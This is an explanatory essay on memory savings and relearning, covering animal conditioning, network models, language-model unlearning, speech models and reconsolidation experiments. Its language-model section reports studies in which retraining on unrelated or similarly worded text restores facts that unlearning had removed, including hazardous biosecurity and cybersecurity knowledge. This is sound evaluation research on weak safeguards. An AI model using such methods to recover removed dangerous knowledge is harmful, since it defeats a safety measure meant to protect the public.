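Ebbinghaus needed 58% less time to relearn his lists of syllables after about 20 minutes than he had needed to learn them at first, and still 21% less after a month. Psychologists have since found such savings in many other kinds of learning. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) gives examples ranging from conditioned responses in animals to the corrections people learn when something distorts the link between what they see and how they move. In one of the clearest examples, Napier, Macrae and Kehoe (1992) taught rabbits to close their inner eyelids at a cue. After extinction, the rabbits relearned the response faster than they had first learned it.

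### Fast and slow reacquisition in animals

Savings after extinction can come from an association that extinction has weakened but not removed, so they do not require a separate, fully preserved memory. Suppose a rabbit responds only when the strength of an association is above 0.3, and each pairing closes a tenth of the gap between the current strength and 1. A rabbit that starts at 0 and a rabbit that extinction has left at 0.2 both fail to respond before training. The first needs four pairings to respond and the second needs two, which gives the second savings of 0.5.

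Gershman uses savings to argue against the idea that extinction simply reverses the changes that conditioning made to synapses, the connections between neurons. When researchers strengthen a synapse with electrical stimulation, reverse the change, and then strengthen it again, the second strengthening takes as long as the first. A synapse that has returned to its starting point therefore shows no savings. This is a good argument against complete reversal but a weaker one against partial reversal, which would leave a residue like the one in the rabbit example.

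*Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2024) uses a network model to show that extinction can act on the original connections and still leave savings. The model learns to respond to a cue as it would to the unconditioned stimulus (US) that follows. After extinction, it relearns the old pairing faster than it learns to pair the cue with a new US. Surprise controls how fast the model learns, so extinction slows as the model's prediction of the US weakens, which probably leaves some of the original change in the weights.

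Weidemann and Kehoe (2003), in *Savings in classical conditioning in the rabbit as a function of extended extinction*, checked for the effects of general practice. They retrained some rabbits on an extinguished cue and trained others on a new one, such as a light after extinction of a tone. Any advantage in learning about the light cannot come from an old association between the light and the unconditioned stimulus.

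Relearning is sometimes slow. Ricker and Bouton reported in 1996 that rats could be slow to relearn that an extinguished cue predicted food. This result is compatible with the original learning having survived extinction, although taken alone it looks like evidence of erasure. *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context* (Bouton and Ricker, 1994) had found renewal in a second chamber with cues for food as well as in fear conditioning. Rats retrained in the extinction chamber may therefore relearn slowly because they keep retrieving the extinction memory there. In that case slow relearning reflects strong suppression, as it did for the lowest-level grammar rules in Luo and colleagues' networks.

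Context can also affect the start of relearning more than its overall course. The review *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* describes rats that had learned to work for alcohol and were later able to do so again. Those that had been through extinction responded less than the others early in the session, but their total responding was similar. They relearned in every context but started responding sooner in the one where they had originally received alcohol. In a later experiment, cues that reminded rats of extinction reduced renewal but did not prevent relearning once alcohol was available.

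The alcohol experiments also measured how hard the rats would work by raising the number of responses needed for each reward until they gave up. Rats that had been through extinction gave up sooner than those that had not, but all the relearning rats worked harder than they had when they first learned. A surviving memory could explain this increase, but so could their longer experience with alcohol, and comparing each rat with its own earlier performance cannot separate the two explanations.

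Experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia* included a better comparison group, animals that had never been trained. Training can sensitize a slug so that it withdraws its siphon, a small tube, more strongly when touched. Gershman describes work by Chen and colleagues, who found that a reminder followed by a drug that blocks protein production returned the number of nerve endings on the relevant neurons to its level before training. A small amount of extra training then restored sensitization in previously trained slugs but did not sensitize untrained ones. Some trace of the original training had therefore survived that the count of nerve endings did not measure. The trace could still have been in the synapses, because the remaining ones differed in shape from those present before training.

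### Free-lunch learning

In all these experiments, researchers retrained the response they measured. A different approach is to retrain some of the lost items and test the others. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut did this with a small network in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), decades before researchers applied the approach to language models. They trained the network to link 100 random patterns of ten zeros and ones to 100 other random patterns, then taught it five new associations, which disrupted the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the original associations, the other 50 initially improved almost as much. Retraining on just ten had nearly the same effect on the other 90.

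The effect is surprising because the associations were random, so learning one gives no information about another. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that each association depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many associations, so retraining on some associations pushes the shared weights back toward their old values, which helps the rest. For a simpler network with no middle layer, they calculated that the first steps of retraining on 50 of 100 associations should improve an association left out of retraining 94% as much as one included in it. The benefit shrinks as retraining goes on.

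Hinton and Plaut wanted to recover old associations without losing the new ones. They gave each connection two weights, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that continually decayed toward zero. During retraining on old associations, the fast weights temporarily canceled the disruption caused by the new learning. When the fast weights decayed, the old associations faded again and the new ones returned. A network can therefore recover old learning quickly without any lasting change to what suppresses it.

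The psychologist James Stone later called this transfer to untaught items "free-lunch learning". A network with two weights is enough to show how it works. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. It has learned the right output for two inputs of length 1:

first input = (1, 0)

second input = (0.6, 0.8)

Forgetting adds a random error to each weight. Call these errors e₁ and e₂, and suppose each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The squared error on the second item is then

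(0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂)²

which has an expected value of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Relearning the first item corrects e₁ and leaves e₂ alone, because the first input does not use the second weight. The error on the second item is now (0.8e₂)², with an expected value of 0.64. The network has had no practice on the second item, but its expected squared error has fallen by 36%.

This is an average, and relearning one item can also increase the error on the other. If both weights are too high by 1, correcting only the first lowers the squared error on the second item from 1.96 to 0.64. If the first is too high by 1 and the second too low by 1, their effects nearly cancel at the start, and correcting only the first raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.64. The expected fall depends on how much the two inputs overlap. Here the overlap is 0.6, so the expected fall is 0.6² = 0.36. If the inputs did not overlap,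 relearning one item would not affect the other.

A network that never learned either item can show the same transfer. Suppose its weights differ from the correct ones by random errors with a variance of 4. When it learns the first item, its expected squared error on the second falls from 4 to 2.56, again a 36% reduction. As Hinton and Plaut point out, the geometry does not depend on the size of the noise. In this example, the evidence of earlier learning is the lower error at the start. Transfer is evidence of earlier learning only if it is greater than in a network that never learned the items.

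Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, called the part of the improvement that depends on the original learning "recovery" and the part that does not "generalization". They argued that earlier explanations had not separated the two. They found recovery without generalization in networks with a middle layer but not in networks without one. Recovery was also greater when retraining moved the weights further back toward the values they had after the original learning.

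The effect of relearning also depends on how the network forgot. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that if forgetting shrinks every weight toward zero, relearning some associations makes performance on the others worse on average. Suppose the correct outputs in the two-weight network are 1 or −1 at random, and both weights decay to 0. The squared error on the second item is then 1. Relearning the first item changes the output for the second to 0.6 if the first item's correct output is 1, or −0.6 if it is −1. The squared error on the second item falls to 0.4² = 0.16 if the two correct outputs match and rises to 1.6² = 2.56 if they differ. The average is 1.36, a 36% increase.

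A never-trained network that starts with all its weights at zero would do equally badly on these arbitrary items. The experimenter therefore has to train a control to find out whether it gains from partial training, and how much. The result also means that a lack of transfer does not prove erasure. If every weight had lost half its strength, the memory would be weaker but its pattern intact, and relearning part of it would still harm the rest.

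Evidence is mixed on whether relearning part of what they have forgotten helps people remember the rest. Stone and Jupp describe an experiment in which people learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard and then partly forgot them. Relearning some positions improved their memory for the others. Some studies find no such benefit, however, and showing people part of a list they have learned can make it harder for them to recall the rest. Hinton and Plaut had anticipated this problem, noting that even if retraining strengthens a memory that is not retaught, the retaught items may become stronger still and compete with it.

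Free-lunch learning can even occur in a network that never learned the items before. Stone (2007), in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, simulated the evolution of networks that had to master two sets of ten associations but could practice only one set. Each generation, networks that performed well on both sets were more likely to pass on their starting weights. Selection therefore favored starting weights that let a network acquire most of the unpracticed set while learning the other for the first time. Judged only by its behavior, such a network would look like one that had learned both sets and forgotten them.

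### Relearning after unlearning in language models

Deeb and Roger's test for unlearning uses the same logic but avoids much of the difficulty with controls because its facts are independent of one another. They applied the test to current unlearning methods, using facts the models had learned in pretraining, and found that retraining on one group of facts recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on the other. Tests on facts added later by fine-tuning can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

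Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, also kept the answers out of the retraining data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on text from and about the Harry Potter novels, had it unlearn the material, and then retrained it on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after retraining. In another experiment, retraining on general facts about the main characters was enough for the model to reproduce passages from one of the novels word for word again.

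The retraining text could not have supplied the missing name or the passages, so the model must have retained them. But its pretraining data almost certainly included Harry Potter as well, so it is hard to tell where the surviving knowledge of the characters came from. Hu and colleagues got similar results with invented authors, who could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. After retraining on questions that left out one of an author's books, models could again produce that book's title. After light unlearning, recovery exceeded 70% in both experiments. Recovery became harder with more unlearning, and further retraining did not always help.

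To find out what makes recovery possible, researchers trained a model on strings of common first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark". They then had it unlearn the strings until it never produced the pair, and retrained it on strings that stopped at "Anthony". When the original strings had contained the pair seven times, the model wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" in 100% of tests after the longest retraining. The rate was 97% with five repetitions, 23% with three, and 0% with one. Since the retraining strings never included "Mark" after "Anthony", the difference must come from what the model had learned before.

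Retraining on other text also brought back the pair, in 20% of tests with lists of women's names and 9% with gibberish. Gibberish contains no information about a particular pair of names, so some of the recovery must come from disturbing the weights in almost any way, as rounding them can.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that recovery depends more on how closely the retraining text resembles the lost material in sentence form than on how closely it is related in topic. Many researchers have assumed that topic matters more. The team first reexamined BLUR, a benchmark that had found the strongest recovery with text on the same topic. Models in BLUR were trained for one pass through retraining sets of different sizes, so they received different numbers of updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of updates and used its best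 score during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even lorem ipsum, the nonsense Latin used as placeholder text, worked about as well as related text.

That comparison is not conclusive. Using each run's best score favors runs whose scores fluctuate. The score also measured how much of the original answer's wording reappeared, so a model that had only regained the ability to write normal sentences would score higher too.

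Their main experiment is stricter. They had a model unlearn ten of 200 invented authors. The test questions gave details such as a birthplace and birth date and asked for the author's full name, and an answer counted only if it contained the complete name. One retraining set had other questions about the same authors. The other had full-name questions about different authors, so it had the same form as the test but a different topic.

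They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

similarity = 1 − (changes needed ÷ length of the longer text)

Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one change, and the longer word has four letters, so the similarity is 0.75. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set with the same form and 0.23 for the set with the same topic.

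Retraining on the set with the same form restored more names for all three unlearning methods. When gradient ascent was stopped after 50 steps, a few retraining updates on other authors' names restored some of the lost names, while questions about the lost authors restored none, even though those questions included the authors' names. One, for example, gave an author's full name and asked where he was born.

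The two-weight network helps to explain this. Relearning one item helps another to the extent that their inputs overlap, and two questions with the same wording overlap even when they are about different people. Unlearning is also less random than the forgetting in that example, because training a model to stop answering many questions of one form suppresses all those answers together, like the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found. Retraining on the same form can reverse this suppression for every author at once, and each author's details can then lead to the right name. In support of this, Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the material in many different ways before unlearning made recovery less likely.

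Similarity of form might also explain a result from Deeb and Roger that Yoon and colleagues cite. Fine-tuning a model on questions about subjects such as chemistry restored its ability to answer business questions it had unlearned. The subjects have little in common, but the questions came from the same multiple-choice exam.

Hu and colleagues' test on hazardous knowledge shows why recovered facts are better evidence than recovered fluency. They had models unlearn material on biological and computer security, then retrained them on general public information that did not contain the test answers. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. For one unlearned model, the average rose from 1.27 to 6.2. But unlearning had left that kind of model writing garbled text, so the higher scores could reflect more coherent, relevant sentences as well as recovered facts. Giving the same articles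 to a model that was never trained on the hazardous material would have helped to separate these two effects.

### A lost first language in children and speech models

The closest comparison between human and network savings concerns children adopted from abroad. Many stop hearing their first language when they are very young and grow up with no conscious memory of it. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that some of it remains. The brains of people adopted from China into French-speaking families responded to Mandarin much like the brains of people who had never stopped hearing it. Adults adopted from Korea into Sweden and the Netherlands relearned distinctions between Korean sounds faster than people with no early exposure. But the Swedish adoptees did worse at judging Korean grammar than Swedish speakers who had not been adopted.

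A common explanation is that the brain is easier to change early in life than later. Plantinga and colleagues tested whether ordinary learning could produce the same result without any such difference. They trained speech-recognition networks, each with about 109 million weights, on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, using about 1,000 hours of recordings each for English, French and German. They left out the usual reduction in learning rate late in training, so that early learning could not survive just because the weights had stopped changing.

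In the main example, a model learned German for 8,400 updates, by which point it got 13.8% of German words wrong. It then trained only on French. One comparison model had learned only French, and the other had learned English before French. English is related to German, so the second comparison model shows how much of any advantage comes from having learned a similar language first.

The model seemed to lose its German quickly. These networks have an encoder, which turns sound into an internal representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation into text. To measure how much German remained, the researchers connected the encoder, as it was being trained on French, to the original German decoder. After 4,000 updates on French, the decoder predicted the next piece of German text correctly 25.9% of the time. With shuffled input in place of the encoder's output, it was correct 25.4%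 of the time, so it was relying almost entirely on the preceding text. By the end of training, the model's accuracy on French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for the model that had learned only French.

This shows that the old decoder could no longer use the encoder's output, but the encoder might still have kept some of what it had learned from German and started to represent the same sounds in a different way. Plantinga and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers to identify German speech sounds from each of the encoder's 12 layers. In the first four layers, the sounds were easier to identify in the model that had once learned German than in the model that had learned only French. The model that had learned English first had a smaller advantage over the French-only model. In the last four layers, neither model had an advantage.

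A second measure compared which of 500 German recordings each model treated as similar. On a scale where 0% is the similarity between a German model and a French one, and 100% is the similarity between two models of the same language, the early layers of the model trained first on German leveled off at 8.3% after about 15,000 French updates. But the model trained first on English was at 6.3%, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so this measure alone does not show a trace specific to German.

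On average, more early training left a larger trace only up to a point. The average trace across four pairs of languages, measured on a slightly different scale, rose from about 4% after 3,400 updates on the first language to about 8% after 5,000. It stayed near its peak until about 6,700 updates and had begun to fall by 8,400. Only the models that switched from English to French kept a larger trace the longer they trained on their first language.

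The relearning test separates German from related languages more clearly. The researchers trained all three kinds of model on German and counted the updates each needed to reach 70% accuracy. The model previously trained on German needed 14.3% fewer than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than the model trained on English first. If the French-only model needed 1,000 updates, the English-first model would need about 983 and the German-first model about 857, so most of the advantage depends on having learned German itself.

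To locate the advantage, the researchers exchanged groups of encoder layers between the former German model and the French-only one. They trained the combined networks on French for 2,000 updates, with most of the weights frozen, to help the transplanted layers fit, and then retrained them on German. Exchanging the first four layers consistently left the smallest difference in relearning speed. This shows that the early layers carry much of the advantage, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim that the advantage disappeared.

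### A memory of German or a better ear for it?

The model's advantage in relearning shows that some of its German survived, but not necessarily any information about German words. The early layers process features of sound that are more basic than whole speech sounds or words. A layer that separates two similar German vowels well would speed up German learning even if the model had lost all information about which words contain them.

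The control with English does not settle this, because German has sounds and combinations of sounds that English lacks. The control shows that the useful features depend on German more than on related languages in general, but a model could learn features suited to German sounds and keep them while losing all the knowledge of the language built on them. The 14% savings would then be real even though the model had lost most of what people mean by knowing German.

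Invented languages would give a clearer answer. Researchers could create two with the same sounds and grammar but different, randomly chosen words. They could train a model on the first language and then on French, copy the model, and teach one invented language to each copy. The copy relearning the first language should be faster if some of the vocabulary survived, but both should learn at the same speed if only features of sound did. Researchers could also reteach half the words and test the model on the other half, as Deeb and Roger did with facts.

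Plantinga and colleagues suggest that early features last because changing the first layers would disturb every later layer. French training can also reuse many features that the model developed for German, so it is less likely to remove them. This may be why the trace lasted while the French in Luo and colleagues' bilingual text model nearly disappeared, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

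The speech models show that a lasting advantage can arise without a brain that becomes harder to change with age. Adoptees may still keep their first language for a different reason, and Plantinga and colleagues say that age-related changes could contribute. The human results fit the idea that the sounds of a language outlast the rest of it, since adoptees relearned Korean sounds quickly but had no advantage in grammar. The experiments on the models looked for traces of sound but have not yet tested separately for grammar.

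## Blocking reconsolidation: erased memory or unreachable memory

In 2000, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux reported that rats lost much of their fear of a tone after one reminder and one infusion of anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production. An adopted child's loss of a first language, by comparison, takes years of hearing another one. Because the rats' loss was so fast and depended on the reminder, the drug seemed to have destroyed the memory rather than caused new learning that opposed it.

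### The case for erasure

Alfei, Ferrer Monti and colleagues describe the most widely supported explanation in *Generalization and Recovery of Post-Retrieval Amnesia*. When an animal retrieves a memory, its brain breaks down some of the proteins that keep the memory stable. The brain must then make new ones, and if a drug prevents this, the original memory does not last.

Sevil Duvarci and Nader tested this explanation in 2004 by looking for renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery, which are signs that a fear has survived extinction. They found none of these in rats after blocking reconsolidation, so the drug had probably not just strengthened extinction. But the result does not separate erasure from inaccessibility, because the fear should also fail to return in a new room or after a delay if the memory survives but the tone cannot retrieve it.

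Other animals regained their fear. Matthew Lattal and Ted Abel reported in 2004 that anisomycin reduced fear in mice that had just revisited the box where they had received shocks, but that this effect disappeared with time. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* (Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues, 2021) lists several more treatments with temporary effects, including anisomycin infused into the hippocampus of rats. An erased memory could not return without new training, so the drug must have left at least part of the memory trace in these animals.

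In *Rehebbilitating Memory*, Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016) point to older experiments in which reminders brought back memories that amnesic treatments seemed to have removed. They think researchers largely ignored these results because the idea of permanent loss fitted the dominant cellular theory of consolidation so well.

### Switching on a lost fear with light

In 2015 Tomás Ryan and others in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory looked for the missing memory in the cells that were active during learning. They tagged these cells in the dentate gyrus of mice so that light could switch them on later. The mice received shocks in a box and, immediately afterwards, an injection of either anisomycin or saline.

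The next day, the mice that had received anisomycin froze much less in that box than the other mice did. A day later, the researchers put all the mice in a different box and switched the light off and on every three minutes. Both groups froze about equally while the light was on, and neither froze while it was off. On the third day the mice went back to the original box, and those that had received anisomycin still showed little fear.

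The light did not simply cause freezing, since it had no such effect in mice that had explored the box without shocks. It also restored freezing in mice given cycloheximide, another drug that blocks protein production, and in mice trained to fear a tone, in which the researchers tagged cells in the amygdala. The light also worked eight days after training. In another test, the light came on only when a mouse entered one part of an enclosure. Mice from both groups avoided that part equally, so the light did more than stop them from moving.

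In all these experiments, researchers gave the drug after training, so the results concern consolidation. Another experiment tested reconsolidation. Two groups of 11 mice learned to fear the box without any drug. Two days later, they returned to the box and then received anisomycin or saline. The next day, the anisomycin group froze much less in the box than the saline group. A day after that, both groups froze when the researchers activated the tagged cells with light.

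The laboratory also recorded from tagged cells in mice that had received anisomycin after training. Normally these cells have stronger synapses than their neighbors and more dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit. The drug removed both differences, but tagged cells in the dentate gyrus were still more likely to connect to tagged cells in the next hippocampal region, CA3, than to untagged ones. The researchers proposed that this pattern of connections may store the memory, while the stronger synapses let natural cues trigger its recall.

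In 2017 Dheeraj Roy and colleagues in the same laboratory called these traces silent engrams. When they made the tagged cells overproduce a protein that promotes spine growth, the original box could again trigger the fear. This is better evidence of a surviving memory than the effect of light, because the mice recalled their fear from an ordinary cue without retraining.

### Did the light restore the memory or bypass the damage?

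The light evidently did not repair the memory, since the box still failed to produce normal fear the next day. In ordinary recall, the sights and smells of the box have to activate the right cells in the dentate gyrus, whereas the light activates them directly. The result therefore shows that everything downstream of those cells still worked, including the learned connection to fear, but leaves open whether the connection from the box to the cells survived.

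Whether such a memory is inaccessible or partly erased depends on what counts as the trace. Learning had strengthened the synapses that carry signals about the box to the tagged cells, and in the drugged mice that strengthening was missing. The drug erased part of the trace if the trace includes that strengthening, but left it intact and out of reach if the trace is only the tagged cells and their connections to one another. Josselyn and Tonegawa define an engram by the lasting changes that underlie a memory, and these seem to include the lost strengthening. "Partly erased" is therefore the more accurate description, even though the remaining part could still produce a normal amount of fear.

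The tag also shows the experimenter which cells were active during training, information the mouse may have lost. Jang and colleagues' test of image classifiers had a similar limitation, because they inserted features from the original network. But the tag does not record whether the mouse received a shock, so the difference between shocked and unshocked mice must have survived in their brains.

In another experiment, the same laboratory tagged cells while mice explored a box without shocks, then injected anisomycin or saline. When the mice returned, the box reactivated fewer of the tagged cells in the anisomycin group. The researchers then shocked the mice elsewhere while using light to activate the tagged cells. Afterwards, both groups froze in the first box, where they had never been shocked, but not in a different one, so the first box could still activate the tagged cells under some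 conditions. Anisomycin may have weakened the box's ability to activate them without eliminating it, or the new learning may have helped restore it.

### A memory that includes the drug

Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio agree with the Tonegawa laboratory that the memory survives in amnesic animals, but they doubt that missing synaptic changes explain why the animals cannot retrieve it. In their view, a memory can absorb new information while active, just after learning or retrieval. A drug such as anisomycin puts the animal in an unusual internal state, which becomes part of the memory. When the animal is later tested without the drug, that state is absent, so an important retrieval cue is missing.

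Giving the drug again shortly before the test should then bring the memory back. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio cite experiments in which this happened, whether the original dose came after training or retrieval, and whether it went into the body or directly into the brain. The drug contains no information about a particular box or tone, so such recovery would mean the memory had survived.

One possible problem is that these drugs can make an animal look frightened. In *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021) found that rats injected with anisomycin or cycloheximide froze more than controls four hours later, even before they heard the tone, probably because they felt ill. An experiment on recovery therefore needs a group that never learned the fear but receives the drug before the test.

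Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio also consider it unlikely that anisomycin given after retrieval could undo the synaptic strengthening produced by training, because by then the synapses have already strengthened and the animal has just shown that it can recall the fear. But reconsolidation theory holds that retrieval makes those earlier changes unstable, so the drug could undo them. The Tonegawa laboratory found that anisomycin given a day after training, without a reminder, left the stronger synapses and extra spines in place. Repeating those recordings in mice that get the drug after a reminder would show whether retrieval makes these changes vulnerable to it.

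### Amnesia that depends on the room

Alfei and colleagues designed experiments for which the two accounts predict opposite results. Their rats received two shocks in one box (A). The next day, the rats spent two minutes without shocks either in A or in a similar box (B) with a different smell, lighting, noise and wall pattern. They then received saline or midazolam, a sedative that strengthens inhibition in the brain and can cause amnesia when given after retrieval. A day later, the researchers measured freezing in A, in B, or in a third similar box (C).

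The rats feared box B as much as box A, so being in B seems to have retrieved the memory. They could also tell the boxes apart. In separate experiments, rats that underwent extinction in B showed renewed fear in A and in C.

Rats that visited B did not lose their fear in every box, though they should have if the drug erases whatever memory the animal has just retrieved. They also did not show the least amnesia in B, though they should have if the experience around retrieval becomes part of the memory, because B would then be the best cue for recalling it.

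| Box before the drug | Box at test | Less fear than after saline? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes |
| A | B | Yes |
| B | B | Yes |
| B | A | No |
| B | C | No |

The erasure account could still hold if B retrieved only the features it shared with A, because the drug would then have spared the fear attached to A's unique features, such as its smell. To test this, Alfei and colleagues gave some rats shocks in B before the drug, since a shock should retrieve everything the rat associates with shocks. The fear in A still survived. They also designed box C so that every feature it shared with A was also present in B. The drug should therefore have removed fear in C along with fear in B, but fear in C survived.

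The experiment with box C used 18 rats in each of six groups. Midazolam clearly reduced fear in B, but the evidence that its effect differed between boxes was borderline (p = 0.05). The contrast between A and B is better supported because it also appeared in smaller experiments.

The overall pattern looks like extinction, because the loss of fear shows up in the box where the treatment took place and the fear returns elsewhere. By the tests that distinguish the three states of a trace, this points to suppression, although two minutes in a box is too short for ordinary extinction. Alfei and colleagues suggest instead that the rats were forming a new, separate memory of B as a frightening place, and that midazolam blocked it. They call the idea speculative, partly because earlier studies had not found that midazolam prevents new fear memories from forming.

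The results are discouraging for therapy whichever explanation is right. Therapists can rarely take patients back to the place where a trauma happened, so they have to use something similar, such as a different dog for someone who fears dogs after being bitten. If people respond as these rats did, the treatment might reduce only the fear of the dog used in the clinic.

### Experiments that found no amnesia

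All these accounts assume that a drug given after retrieval reliably causes amnesia, but several laboratories have failed to reproduce this effect. *Limited replicability of drug-induced amnesia after contextual fear memory retrieval in rats* (2019) reports a long series of attempts with midazolam, propranolol and cycloheximide, including exact copies of published experiments. Most of these attempts produced no amnesia.

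Schroyens and colleagues then compared their own results with the published ones, using a standard measure of effect size:

effect size = (average freezing after saline − average freezing after the drug) ÷ standard deviation

If the saline group freezes for 60% of the test and the drug group for 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the effect size is 1. Most of the 33 published midazolam comparisons they found had larger effects, and several exceeded 4. Their own 27 comparisons, with 324 rats in total, had an average effect size of 0.04.

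Seven of the experiments copied published midazolam studies as closely as possible. They succeeded only when an experimenter from the original research ran them in the original laboratory.

| Original experimenter | Original laboratory | Number of rats | Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 and 19 | Both times |
| Yes | No | 12 and 15 | Neither time |
| No | Yes | 16 | No |
| No | No | 12 and 12 | Neither time |

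This pattern is hard to explain by chance alone, because most of the failed attempts would probably have detected effects as large as the published ones. Something about the combination of person, place and animals seems to matter, but nobody knows what. Alfei and colleagues ran their context experiments in Córdoba, Argentina, in a laboratory that had published some of the original midazolam results, so it is unclear whether other laboratories would find the same pattern.

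Schroyens and colleagues examined 95 comparisons from 52 papers, covering 1,896 rats and mice and four drugs, to find out whether the wider literature is misleading. Small experiments give less precise results than large ones, so their estimates should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. In these papers, small experiments with weak or negative results were missing, and many results were only just statistically significant. Real differences between laboratories can produce a similar imbalance, but this one remained after the analysis accounted for the drug and the research group. The most likely reason is that many experiments that found no amnesia were never published.

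Those results concern fear of a place. Luyten and colleagues studied fear of a tone, as Nader had, in seven experiments with between 5 and 14 rats in each group. Four used propranolol, two used rapamycin (which also blocks protein production), and one compared anisomycin and cycloheximide. None produced amnesia, and the combined data were about ten times as likely if the drugs had no amnesic effect as if they had one.

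The doses were high enough to affect the body, since rats that received the protein blockers gained less weight. Cycloheximide also weakened the rats' memory of extinction. However, it did not weaken a new fear memory, since rats that received it straight after training froze more than controls the next day. This leaves some doubt about whether the injections could have disrupted a fear memory. Luyten and colleagues copied Nader's behavioral procedure in one experiment, but they injected the drugs into the body, while Nader put anisomycin directly into the amygdala. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the clinical use of these drugs than against his original finding.

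*Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice* (Cox, Faliagkas and colleagues, 2022) reports 12 experiments, 11 of which tested fear after drug treatment, with 8 to 12 mice in each group. The researchers varied the strength and number of shocks, the time of day and the injection volume, and in some experiments they added anisomycin. The closest they came to amnesia was a small reduction in fear when they pooled two propranolol experiments (p = 0.059), but later experiments did not repeat it. Some mice froze very little before the drug, which left little fear to remove, but excluding them did not produce a reliable effect. One coauthor, Merel Kindt, had co-founded a clinic that offers reconsolidation-based treatment, so the team had no obvious reason to want this result.

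### Propranolol in people

Anisomycin would be too toxic for people at the doses used in animals, so experiments on human fear have mostly used propranolol, which blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline. A laboratory in Amsterdam reported several successes. According to *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, people in these experiments who took the drug around the time of retrieval no longer showed a fear response, even after reinstatement or a month later. They still remembered the facts of what had happened, so even if the treatment erased something, it did not erase everything they had learned.

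The same laboratory later had trouble repeating these results. In *Noradrenergic blockade of memory reconsolidation* (2014), 44 people learned to fear a cue and took 40 milligrams of propranolol before retrieval the next day. Their startle response to the cue was no weaker on the third day. Extinction also did not reduce the response as it usually does, so these participants may have been unusually resistant to losing their fear.

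*In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* found no effect whether people retrieved the memory in the original setting or a new one, though they had learned the fear only weakly. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022) failed to replicate one of the laboratory's own successes. That failure is hard to interpret because the comparison groups, which should have kept their fear, did not clearly show it either. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* reports that propranolol can reduce human fear, but only temporarily.

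### The reply that the memory never became unstable

Defenders of reconsolidation can answer that retrieval does not always make a memory unstable, in which case the drug has nothing to disrupt. Some evidence supports this. In one published midazolam study that Schroyens and colleagues include, the effect size was 0.04 when rats spent one minute in the training box before the drug and 3.53 when they spent four minutes, with 12 rats in each comparison. Old or strong memories may also need longer reminders.

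A memory also seems to become unstable only when events contradict it, so a reminder that goes exactly as expected should leave it stable. Alfei and colleagues gave rats further shocks in box B before injecting midazolam. For eight rats, the shocks came at the same times as in the original training, and for eight others they came 30 seconds earlier. The second group later showed much less fear than the first.

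The reply makes the theory impossible to disprove when the only evidence that a memory became unstable is that the drug worked, because any failure can then be explained by saying the memory stayed stable. Luyten and colleagues point out that their reminders were much like those in successful studies. A tone without its usual shock should also have been surprising.

Testing the reply requires a sign of instability other than later amnesia. Earlier research, some of it from Cox and colleagues' own group, had found that when a reminder destabilizes a fear memory, synapses in the hippocampus lose some of their receptors containing the protein GluA2. Cox and colleagues measured this protein an hour after the reminder in 32 mice, some of which had never received shocks, and found about the same level in all the groups. This supports the idea that the memories had stayed stable, but it does not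 explain why a procedure that once destabilized such memories no longer did.

Measuring GluA2 requires killing the mouse, so researchers cannot then test that animal's memory. They could instead divide a large group of mice at random after the reminder, measure GluA2 in half of them, and give the other half anisomycin or saline before testing their fear. Repeating this with reminders of different lengths would show whether GluA2 levels predict amnesia. If anisomycin repeatedly failed to cause amnesia after reminders that lowered GluA2, the memory's stability would no longer explain those failures. Cox and colleagues also suggest giving animals a drug that makes memories easier to destabilize. If stability is the obstacle, some experiments that failed to produce amnesia should succeed when this drug is added.

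### Extinction soon after retrieval

If a memory is unstable for a while after retrieval, new learning during that time might change the memory itself instead of forming a competing one. Marie Monfils and colleagues tested this in rats in 2009. They played a single tone as a reminder, waited, and then began ordinary extinction while the memory should still have been unstable. The fear was less likely to return than after extinction without the reminder. Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported a similar result in people in 2010. Extinction prevented the fear from returning when it took place ten minutes after a reminder, but not when it took place six hours after.

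The method is attractive because it needs no drug and adds only a pause to a familiar treatment. If both groups hear the same number of tones and differ only in the pause after the first, extra practice cannot explain the benefit.

Other researchers have not always found the benefit. Schroyens and colleagues cite three published failures, and Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in their review *How Fear Memory is Updated*, call the method promising but its results mixed. They also note that it is hard to predict whether a given reminder will lead to reconsolidation or extinction. That makes failures of this method as hard to interpret as failures with drugs.

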